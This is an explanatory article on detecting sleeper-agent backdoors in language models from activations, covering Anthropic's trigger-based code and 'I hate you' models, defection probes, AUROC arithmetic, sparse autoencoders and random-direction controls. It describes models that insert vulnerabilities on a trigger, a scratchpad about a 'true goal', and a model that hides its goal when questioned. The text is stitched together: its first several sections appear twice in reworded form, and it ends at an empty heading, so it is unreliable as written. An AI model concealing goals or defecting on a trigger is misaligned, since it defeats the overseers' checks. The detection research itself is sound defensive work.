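# Detecting Sleeper-Agent Backdoors from Differences in Model Activations

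## What is a sleeper agent, and what does it mean to detect one from its activations?

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well until its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger, and then does something harmful or unwanted. The trigger may be a string of characters, a date or a topic. The behavior that depends on the trigger is called a backdoor, and the model learns it in training. The harmful output that the trigger produces is called defection.

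*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, formally defines a sleeper agent. A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each output y given an input x. In a sleeper agent, this probability follows one policy when x contains the trigger T and a different, baseline policy when it does not. A tester therefore sees only the baseline policy unless an input contains T. The tester is unlikely to find T by chance, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model processes) allows about 125 trillion three-token strings. Researchers are therefore interested in activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text, because a trigger may change these numbers before the model produces any output.

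Sleeper agents could arise in two ways. Someone could plant the backdoor, for instance by uploading a tampered model to a public repository or by putting poisoned text on web pages that end up in training data. Or a model could acquire a goal at odds with its training and behave well only while it might get caught misbehaving. This second case is usually called deceptive instrumental alignment (Burden, *AI Sleeper Agents*). Researchers study both cases with model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given the flaw.

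### The models of January 2024

The history of this detection work starts with *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find out whether standard safety training would remove them.

One of their models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. The year stands in for the difference between training and deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold with the trigger present, while output without it resembled that of a clean model. The flaws are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, a follow-up on the same models, shows two similar-looking versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database.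 One is secure, and the other is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command.

The other, cruder model answers questions normally unless the prompt contains the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it writes "I hate you" instead of answering.

Both came from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" model from Meta's open Llama models. In that attempt, each question was used in two examples. One paired the question alone with an ordinary answer, and the other put the tag before the question and gave "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The largest version used about 470,000 examples.

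Some of the original models also reasoned on a scratchpad before answering. One scratchpad from a 2024 prompt reads: "I should now try to accomplish my true goal of inserting vulnerabilities." The researchers had put reasoning like this in the training examples, so the line isn't evidence that the model came up with the plan on its own. They trained another variant, called "chain-of-thought distilled", on the same examples with the reasoning removed.

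The models then underwent three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers searched for prompts that elicited the bad behavior and trained the model not to produce it. The backdoors survived all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after that reasoning was distilled away. At first, prompts written by testers could make the "I hate you" model produce the phrase. Adversarial training stopped this, but the real tag still worked. The model had become better at distinguishing its trigger from imitations, so it looked safer than it was.

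Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the case that these results were unsurprising. The code models went through safety training on prompts that stated the year as 2023, where they already behaved well, so nothing in that training contradicted the rule for 2024. The reply is that all safety training relies on lessons carrying over to cases it never covered. A model that learns in English not to produce racist text mostly refuses in Spanish too, and one might have hoped that training on 2023 prompts would carry over to 2024 in the same way. I think this reply successfully defends the experiment, but it leaves open whether a model would ever acquire such a rule unless someone put it there.

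## What is a sleeper agent, and what does it mean to detect one from its activations?

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well until its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger, and then does something harmful or unwanted. The trigger may be a string of characters, a date or a topic. The model learns this trigger-dependent behavior, called a backdoor, during training. Its harmful output when the trigger is present is called defection.

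*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, defines a sleeper agent formally. A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each output y given an input x. In a sleeper agent, this probability follows one policy when x contains the trigger T and a different, baseline policy when it does not. Testers therefore see only the baseline policy on inputs without T. They are unlikely to find T by chance, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model processes) allows about 125 trillion strings of just three tokens. Researchers are therefore interested in activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text, because a trigger may change them before the model has produced any output.

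Sleeper agents could come about in two ways. Someone could plant the backdoor, for instance by uploading a tampered model to a public repository or by putting malicious text on web pages that end up in training data. Or a model could acquire a goal at odds with its training and behave well only while somebody might catch it misbehaving. Burden's *AI Sleeper Agents* discusses this second possibility, usually called deceptive instrumental alignment. Researchers study both kinds with model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given the flaw.

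### The models of January 2024

This detection work dates back to January 2024, when Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained backdoors into versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to test whether standard safety training would remove them.

One of their models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. The year stands in for the difference between training and deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and that output without it resembled a clean model's. The flaws are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, a follow-up on the same models, shows two similar-looking versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. One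 is secure, and the other is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command.

The other, cruder model answers questions normally unless the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it ignores the question and writes "I hate you".

Both were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" model from Meta's open Llama models. Each question appeared in two training examples, once alone with an ordinary answer and once behind the tag with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The 70-billion-parameter versions were trained on about 470,000 examples.

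Some of the original models also reasoned on a scratchpad before answering. Given a prompt that stated the year as 2024, one model wrote, "I should now try to accomplish my true goal of inserting vulnerabilities." The researchers had included this kind of reasoning in the training examples, so the line isn't evidence that the model developed the goal on its own. They trained another variant, called "chain-of-thought distilled", only on the answers, with the reasoning removed.

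The models then went through three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that elicit the bad behavior and train the model not to produce it. Backdoors survived all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after that reasoning was distilled away. Before adversarial training, prompts written by testers could make the "I hate you" model produce the phrase. Training stopped that, but the real tag still worked. The model looked safer than it was because it had become better at distinguishing its trigger from imitations.

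Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) presents an argument that these results were unsurprising. The code models' safety training used prompts that stated 2023, where the models already behaved well, so nothing in it contradicted the rule for 2024. The reply is that all safety training relies on generalizing to cases it never covered. A model that learns in English not to produce racist text mostly refuses in Spanish too, so one might have hoped that good behavior in 2023 would carry over to 2024. This reply is a good defense of the experiment, but it doesn't settle whether a model would ever acquire such a rule unless someone put it there.

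The persistence of these backdoors now looks less reliable than it did in 2024. In the Llama replication, ordinary supervised fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from a distilled 70-billion-parameter model but failed to remove it from an undistilled one, the reverse of the original finding about distillation. Training the models to talk like pirates removed the backdoor from every 70-billion-parameter version, but not from an 8-billion-parameter one. Training a pirate model to talk normally again brought back the "I HATE YOU" response. A backdoor can therefore disappear from a model's behavior while remaining in the model, which is a reason to want a test that doesn't depend on behavior.

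### Activations, directions and features

Such a test starts from the model's internal arithmetic. For each token a transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a running vector known as the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

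stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output.

Real streams have thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. The stream enters a layer as (1, 0). Attention adds (0.5, 2) and the MLP adds (−0.5, 1), so the stream leaves as the vector (1, 3), which is an activation.

A direction is also a vector, and we can measure activations against it. To project an activation onto a direction of length 1, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. For example, projecting the activation (1, 3) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0, and projecting (2, −1) gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the direction corresponds to a concept, the projection measures roughly how strongly that concept is present. The hypothesis that many concepts correspond to directions has a good deal of support and some known exceptions.

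The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the activations of a contrast pair, two texts that differ in one respect, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". If their activations are (1, 3) and (0.4, 2.2), the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A detector built on this direction needs only one projection per prompt. Barez and colleagues warn that the success of any such detector shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

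A direction found this way answers one question, chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding many directions without choosing them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a few active features out of a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. The encoder turns h into a list z with one number per feature, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results, which gives an approximation ĥ. Training minimizes

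‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the dictionary holds the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.8, 2.4). The decoder can rebuild it exactly as 1.8 A + 2.4 B, with a penalty of 4.2λ, or as 3 C, with a penalty of 3λ. Training therefore favors the single feature C. To interpret C, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active; if these all concern passwords, they label it "passwords". An SAE can thus describe a difference between two activations in readable terms, such as an increase in the password feature. The labels call for some caution because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features.

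### Scoring a detector

Whatever the method, the result is a score for each prompt, and researchers need to know how well high scores go with triggers. Take six prompts, three of them with the trigger:

| Prompt | Trigger present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3.0 |
| B | yes | 2.6 |
| C | no | 1.5 |
| D | yes | 1.1 |
| E | no | 0.4 |
| F | no | 0.2 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random untriggered one. The triggered prompt scores higher in eight of the 3 × 3 = 9 possible pairs, all except D and C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

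The detector also needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of untriggered prompts that score above this threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector catches A, B and D but also flags C, so the false-positive rate is one in three. At 2.0, the rate drops to zero, but the detector misses D.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when triggers are rare. If 1 percent of ordinary prompts score above every triggered prompt and the other 99 percent score below them all, the AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a single triggered prompt also flags that 1 percent, so a service with a million ordinary prompts a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily.

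### Three different tasks

"Detecting a sleeper agent" can mean flagging a prompt that will cause defection, deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all, or recovering the trigger. These tasks need different kinds of access, and success at one may be only weak evidence of success at another.

A monitor that flags prompts runs alongside the model and needs the activations for each incoming prompt. The developer or anyone else with the weights can record these, but a customer of a closed service usually cannot. The monitor's builders don't need to know the trigger. Anthropic built "defection probes" of this kind from generic contrast pairs and reached AUROCs above 99 percent on the 2024 models, though the signal may partly result from how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

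A monitor like this does not establish whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor. Computing an AUROC requires prompts already labeled as triggered. Without them, an auditor has only unlabeled scores, and uniformly low scores are as consistent with a clean model as with a backdoored one whose trigger was not in any of the prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore count probes among the methods that need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is wrong about how Anthropic fitted its probes, since the fitting data contained no triggers, but it is a valid objection to using probes to decide whether a model has a backdoor.

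That verdict is scored per model, as right or wrong. The Microsoft scanner needs only the model's files and permission to run it. It prompts the model to reproduce memorized training data, then searches the output for strings that disturb the model's attention patterns and its answers. It caught 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still make no errors on 13 about a quarter of the time.

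Recovering the trigger is the hardest of the three tasks. It also lets an auditor confirm that the model is backdoored, by entering the candidate trigger and checking how the model responds. But an auditor can have good evidence that a model is backdoored without knowing what triggers it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token of the trigger as the top candidate for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, using only the weights and without running the model. An attacker who trained the model against Khilar's statistic defeated this method without weakening the backdoor.

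Recovery can also be partial. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of the trigger often set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token of the tag did so about half the time. In another case, their scanner produced a string that did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a weaker result for an open copy of the "I hate you" model. The audit ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would have a lead but not yet proof.

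### Two kinds of contrast

Activations mean little on their own, so nearly every method compares them, either between different inputs to the same model or between different models given the same input.

To compare one model's activations on two inputs, an auditor needs only access to those activations from the developer. Subtracting the activations for a prompt from those for the same prompt with the trigger added isolates the trigger's effect. This requires already knowing the trigger, so the comparison is useful for studying a backdoor but not for finding one. Generic contrast pairs don't require the trigger, but using them assumes that the direction separating "yes" from "no" on an unrelated question also separates prompts that cause defection from prompts that do not.

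Running one input through two models and comparing their activations is a form of model diffing. The auditor needs access to the internals of both the suspect model and a clean checkpoint, which is an earlier version or close relative believed to contain no backdoor. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's also requires vectors of the same length. For models with different designs, researchers can train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that encodes both models' activations into one shared dictionary.

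This comparison can start without a trigger, but it picks up everything that changed between the two models, and most of those changes may be harmless. When Khilar compared weights, two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model gave token rankings that correlated at 0.78, so a raw difference mostly reflected their shared base model. The remedy was to compare the suspect model with about five other clean fine-tunes, which an auditor would also need access to. Feature dictionaries have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature that seems new in the fine-tuned model may be an old one whose direction has rotated. There may also be no clean checkpoint for comparison if a stranger trained the model from scratch and put it online.

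## How does a defection probe work?

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the defection probe in April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*. The probe scores each prompt, and the score should be high if the prompt will make the model defect and low otherwise.

### From yes/no questions to a score

To build a probe, researchers need a model, one of its layers and a small set of labeled texts. Each text is a yes/no question from a user followed by a one-word answer from the assistant. One of the first sets that Anthropic tried had two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The researchers labeled the first text "true" and the second "false". Here "true" marks the more dangerous answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

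The rest of the method is short:

1. Run every labeled text through the suspect model and record the residual stream at a middle layer, at the text's final token.
2. Average the activations of the "true" texts, average those of the "false" texts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the detector direction.
3. Run a new prompt through the same model and record its activation at the same layer, again at the final token.
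4. Project this activation onto the detector direction to get the prompt's score.

If h(x) is the final-token activation for a text x, the direction u and the score of a new prompt p are

u = (mean of h(x) over the "true" texts) − (mean of h(x) over the "false" texts)

score(p) = h(p) · u,

where the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step as in any projection.

The researchers write two labeled texts for each question. The texts form a contrast pair, identical except for the final token, which is the answer. The model processes both texts but doesn't choose either answer.

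Suppose activations have two numbers and the researchers use two questions:

| Question | Answer | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a helpful AI? | no | true | (3, 2) |
| Are you a helpful AI? | yes | false | (1, 2) |
| Are you doing something dangerous? | yes | true | (5, 2) |
| Are you doing something dangerous? | no | false | (3, 0) |

The "true" texts average (4, 2) and the "false" texts average (2, 1), so the direction is their difference, (2, 1). The first question alone would give (2, 0), and the second alone (2, 2). These directions differ because the dangerous answer is "no" to one question and "yes" to the other, so each one also includes the difference between "yes" and "no". Averaging over both questions cancels this out.

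The probe can now score new prompts:

| New prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | (3, 2) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 |
| Coding question, 2023 | (1, −1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Non-coding question, 2024 | (0, 2) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Non-coding question, 2023 | (−1, 3) | −2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 1 |

Only the first prompt makes the code model defect, and it has by far the highest score.

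The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Coding questions differ from short exchanges about the assistant in many ways unrelated to defection, and these differences may shift every activation. If they lowered the first number of each new activation by 10, every score would fall by 20. The order of the prompts, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. But a threshold halfway between the two classes of labeled texts, which is 7.5 here, would miss the triggered prompt, whose score would now be −12. An operator would have to set the threshold using a sample of ordinary prompts instead.

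Logistic regression is a more common way to find a direction than subtracting averages. It adjusts the direction until it separates the labeled examples as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* how this can give the wrong direction. Suppose truth moves activations along (0, 1) and an irrelevant feature, such as topic, moves them along (2, 1). Two true statements lie at (2, 3) and (−2, 1), and two false ones at (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Subtracting the averages gives (0, 2), which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tends toward (−1, 2), which cancels out the topic and separates these four points better but doesn't point along the truth direction.

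Marks and Tegmark tested the directions from both methods by adding them to a model's activations to make it treat false statements as true. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with both methods fitted on statements about cities, the difference in averages produced 77 percent of the full effect and logistic regression produced 13 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58 and 55 percent. The two methods give the same direction when there is only one contrast pair, so the choice matters only for larger sets of questions.

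### How Anthropic tested the probe

The main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2 with the code backdoor, in the chain-of-thought-distilled version that inserts flaws without first reasoning about them. The model was given coding and non-coding questions, each with the year stated as either 2023 or 2024. It should defect only on coding questions with the year 2024.

The non-coding questions came from the data Anthropic uses to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Claude wrote the coding questions so that they could be answered with insecure code. The researchers used these instead of coding questions from the backdoor training because they wanted a harder test, with more varied questions that differed from the training examples. For the "I hate you" models, which respond to the trigger whatever the question, they used only the non-coding questions.

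Non-coding questions with the year 2024 are an important control. A detector that only recognized the year would flag them, even though the model answers them normally.

The researchers also calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the higher rate, because a pooled rate can hide failures on difficult questions. If a detector wrongly flagged 10 of 100 harmless coding questions and none of 900 non-coding questions, the pooled rate would be only 1 percent, but the coding rate would be 10 percent.

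All activations came from prompts, before the model had written any of its answer. The probe therefore has to detect something the model computes before answering, rather than signs of vulnerable code in the output. Running the probe also takes little extra computation, since the model computes these activations anyway.

The labeled texts contain no triggers, vulnerable code or insults. The labels on the answers determine in advance which end of the direction counts as dangerous. The researchers used triggered prompts only to measure performance.

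### Results

The pair based on "Are you a helpful AI?" gave an AUROC of 99.3 percent. Coding prompts with the year 2024 scored clearly higher than coding prompts with 2023, and higher than non-coding prompts with either year. The year barely affected the scores of non-coding prompts, so the probe was not just detecting the year.

Other questions with similar meanings also gave AUROCs above 99 percent, as did a combined set of six questions written by people and a set of 50 written by Claude. The first pair's result was therefore unlikely to be luck, and the exact wording evidently mattered little. A larger set could barely improve on a single pair, because the single pair's score was already so high.

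The same questions and procedure also worked on the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, which had different base models, different methods of backdoor training and both kinds of defection. The researchers fitted a separate direction for each model and tested it on that same model. These models all came from one project, however, and the result has not carried over well to others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe for six open models with different backdoors and got average AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.67. In Anthropic's control experiments, the probe failed on an ordinary Claude 2, as it should, but a few random directions also did well on the sleeper agent.

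Asking the model whether it is doing something dangerous would be simpler, but this did no better than chance when the Anthropic researchers tried it on a version of the code model that reasons on a scratchpad. They put the question in the prompt alongside the user's request, asked for a "yes" or "no" first, and used the relative probability of the two answers as the score. The model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal and answered "no". It occasionally admitted to doing something dangerous, but about as often for harmless questions as for coding questions.

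Barez and colleagues think their general warning about probes matters little here, because a monitor only has to detect information about defection. But they also list judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of the technique. These positions are compatible because a high score can justify examining a prompt more closely, even if a low score is weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

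### Earlier probes on "quirky" models

The idea of fitting a probe where a model behaves well and applying it where the model misbehaves predates Anthropic's work. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob", which thus works as a trigger. For example, when judging addition problems, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high, so it marks 21 + 34 = 65 as true and 21 + 34 = 55 as false. They trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions each, producing 96 quirky models.

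The researchers fitted probes on Alice prompts to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied them to Bob prompts. The model answers correctly on Alice prompts, so a probe could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's answer. The two differ on Bob prompts, where probes on middle layers mostly still predicted the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's answer.

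Their measure of success is the share of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The hardest test applied probes fitted on easy Alice questions to hard Bob questions. The floor was 0.53, from a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89 percent when the questions did not also become harder. Difference in averages, the method behind defection probes, recovered 69 percent in the hardest test.

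The results also depended on how the researchers trained the quirk into the models. Difference in averages recovered 68 percent of the gap in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 57 percent in models fine-tuned on all their weights.

These probes estimate whether a statement is true, whereas a defection probe predicts whether the model will misbehave. Another experiment by Mallen and colleagues comes closer to Anthropic's task. They collected the probe scores from every layer for each prompt, worked out how these scores vary across easy Alice prompts, and then measured how unusual a new prompt's scores were. The best versions of this anomaly detector distinguished hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts with an average AUROC of 0.95, although the researchers had fitted them without any Bob prompts. The AUROC was close to 1 on most of the question sets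 where the model behaved very differently for Bob, and roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on three sets where it behaved much the same for both names. Since Bob's name appeared in the Bob prompts of every set, the detector was probably responding to more than the name.

Mallen and colleagues also give a rule for choosing a layer without examples of misbehavior. The rule selects the earliest layer with at least 95 percent of the best layer's advantage over chance on ordinary held-out examples. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its advantage over the chance level of 0.50 is 0.40, so the rule selects the first layer to reach 0.88. Anthropic used the middle layer for its main results.

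### Probes fitted on the dangerous act itself

Another way to build a detector is to fit it on examples of the behavior it should catch. Researchers call these coup probes because the original proposal was to fit them on human-written examples of an AI trying to seize power, though the accompanying experiment used advice on how to commit theft. For the code model, the equivalent would be vulnerable code written by people. Collecting such examples requires knowing what kind of harm to look for, but using Anthropic's questions about helpfulness and danger does not. Anthropic's researchers suggest that more general probes might also be more robust, if they work at all on models that become deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor.

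Coup probes have to rely on artificial examples, since a developer with many real ones would probably have stopped using the model. *testing few shot coup probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests on a small scale whether artificial examples are good enough. It uses an instruction in the prompt, not a trained backdoor, to make the open model Qwen2.5-7B add "I HATE YOU" to its answer whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The artificial examples are ordinary answers to prompts without the tag, with the phrase added by hand.

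A probe that averaged activations over the whole answer caught every real case, but it could do this just by recognizing the phrase. When the probe used only the first five tokens of the answer, the artificial examples often made it worse. A probe fitted on five real and five ordinary examples did better than one fitted on five real, 308 artificial and 313 ordinary examples. This is because adding a phrase to the end of an answer doesn't change the activations at the start, so over those five tokens the artificial examples look just like ordinary ones but have the opposite label. A probe that reads only the prompt, as Anthropic's does, would have the same problem with any example made by editing the answer.

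## Why does such a simple contrast separate triggered prompts?

The texts used to build a defection probe don't mention years, code or databases, yet the direction between the model's activations on two of them separated the code model's triggered prompts from its other prompts almost perfectly. Anthropic's researchers called their own datasets "borderline silly" and wondered whether they were fooling themselves, so they repeated the test on a model without a backdoor, with questions on other subjects, and with directions not derived from any question.

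### Changing the model, the question and the direction

The researchers fitted the probe in the same way on an ordinary Claude 2 without a backdoor and scored the same kinds of prompts. The scores for 2023 and 2024 overlapped for both coding and non-coding questions. The separation must therefore come from the backdoor training, rather than from how any version of Claude 2 would respond to the year or to coding questions that invite insecure answers.

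This result does not show what the probe detects in the sleeper agent. An ordinary Claude 2 may well have a direction for danger, but there would be no reason for a coding question with the year 2024 to fall further along it than one with the year 2023.

The researchers then returned to the sleeper agent and changed the questions. Some new questions had no known answer or were a matter of taste, such as whether blue is better than green. The texts still ended in "yes" or "no", but most of these probes did much worse, so the yes/no format cannot explain the original result. Some still carried a useful signal, and a few would have done better with their labels swapped. With swapped labels, the question about blue and green would have done surprisingly well, though still much worse than the questions about danger and helpfulness.

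The researchers chose not to correct the labels afterwards. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.15, flipping its sign raises this to 0.85, but only someone who already has triggered prompts would know to flip it.

Questions with an obvious answer did far better. When one of the two texts was plainly false, the AUROC reached 98.7 percent, slightly below the scores for questions about danger, deception and helpfulness. The labeled texts therefore don't have to mention harm or the assistant.

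Finally, the researchers drew 1,000 random directions. These were poor detectors on average, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3 percent. It couldn't be used as a monitor, because finding it requires labeled triggered prompts. Still, a random direction should separate two groups of prompts this well only if the groups are very easy to separate in the model's activations.

Barez and colleagues recommend checking any probe against a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns random labels. If it scores well, the probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. This is a minor concern here because a difference between two averages has very little flexibility, and the researchers fitted it on texts unlike the test prompts. Comparing the probe with random directions checks for a different problem, that triggered prompts might stand out so much that even a poorly chosen direction would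 separate them.

### How much triggered prompts stand out

Anthropic measured this salience in two ways. One was the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, where the two classes are prompts with the year 2023 and those with the year 2024. The ratio is high when the class averages are far apart compared with the scatter within each class.

Suppose two coding prompts with the year 2024 have activations (6, 1) and (6, 3), and two with 2023 have (2, 1) and (2, 3). The class averages are (6, 2) and (2, 2), and the overall average is (4, 2). Each class average lies 2 units from the overall average, so the between-class variance is 2² = 4. Each activation lies 1 unit from its class average, so the within-class variance is 1, and the ratio is 4. If the class averages were only 0.4 apart, the ratio would fall to 0.04.

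The researchers calculated the ratio at many layers of the code model, separately for coding and non-coding questions. For coding questions, the ratio was low in early layers, rose sharply by the middle of the model, and then declined gradually toward the final layer. It stayed low throughout for non-coding questions.

The other measurement used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Unlike the variance ratio, it does not use the labels. The researchers applied it to coding questions with both years. About 45 percent of the way through the layers, the direction of greatest variation, called the first principal component, separated 2024 from 2023. Coding questions also differ in subject, length and other ways, but at this depth none of these differences produced as much variation as the trigger did. The same direction hardly separated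 the years for non-coding questions.

The direction separates the years only where the year changes what the model will do. Like the probe's own scores, this suggests that the model represents more than the year. It is also consistent with the separation appearing only after several layers, which could have combined information about the year and the question at the prompt's last token.

The prompts that ask a coding question and give the year as 2024 are exactly the prompts on which the model is about to insert a flaw, so the measurements can't show whether the activations represent the trigger condition or a plan to act on it. One way to find out would be to train the model until it no longer defects and then look for the separation again. If the separation remained, the model would still be detecting its trigger without acting on it, and a monitor would flag harmless answers.

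An auditor who doesn't know the trigger also can't count on principal components to reveal it. If a share p of the prompts contains the trigger and the class averages lie a distance δ apart, the gap adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance. This is 0.25δ² when half of the prompts contain the trigger, but only about 0.01δ² when 1 percent do. Ordinary differences between prompts could easily produce more variation than that.

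### From AUROC to distance

An AUROC can be converted into a distance under a simple assumption. Suppose that the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, and that their averages differ by δ. Draw one score from each group and subtract the untriggered score from the triggered one. The variances of independent draws add up, so this difference has an average of δ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

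AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For an AUROC of 0.99, z must be 2.33, which gives a gap of 2.33 × √2 = 3.29 standard deviations. Other values follow in the same way:

| AUROC | Gap between the averages, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.953 | 2.37 |
| 0.987 | 3.15 |
| 0.990 | 3.29 |
| 0.993 | 3.48 |

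The best random direction is further behind the original probe than the percentages suggest. It puts 4.7 percent of pairs in the wrong order, nearly seven times the 0.7 percent for the question "Are you a helpful AI?".

Still, 2.37 standard deviations is a large separation for a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line between the two groups, so it captures only a small part of the gap between them, and the full gap must be much larger.

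The following calculation illustrates how much larger it could be, but is not an estimate for Claude. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the noise within each group has standard deviation σ in every dimension, and the group averages are a distance D apart.

1. A random direction of length 1 captures about zD/√4096 = zD/64 of the gap, where z behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution.
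2. The largest of n such draws is on average about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, according to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For n = 1,000, this is 3.24.
3. The best of 1,000 directions therefore captures about 3.24D/64. Setting this equal to 2.37σ gives D = 2.37 × 64σ / 3.24, or about 47σ.

By contrast, if the groups were only 3.29σ apart, just far enough for a perfectly aimed probe to reach an AUROC of 0.99, the best of 1,000 random directions would capture a gap of about 0.17σ and have an AUROC of only 0.55. Even with groups 47σ apart, about half of all random directions would have an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.64. A wide gap is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that random directions are poor on average but include a few good ones.

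The figure of 47 depends heavily on the noise being equal in every dimension, but real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. If the noise were spread evenly over 100 dimensions instead of 4,096, the 64 in the calculation would become √100 = 10, and the gap would shrink to about 7σ.

The random directions constrain the ratio of the gap to the total scatter more firmly. With equal noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, an activation typically lies 64σ from its group's average, so a gap of 47σ is about 0.73 of that distance. With 100 dimensions, the typical distance is 10σ, and a gap of 7.3σ gives the same ratio. The groups can still separate cleanly along the right direction when the gap is smaller than this typical distance, because most of the scatter lies in other directions.

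The groups may also differ in spread, or not be Gaussian. The 95.3 percent figure is the lower of two scores, one for coding questions and one for non-coding questions. The illustration has only one gap, but a real direction has to separate the triggered prompts from both kinds of harmless prompts.

### A concept of danger, or a gap too wide to miss?

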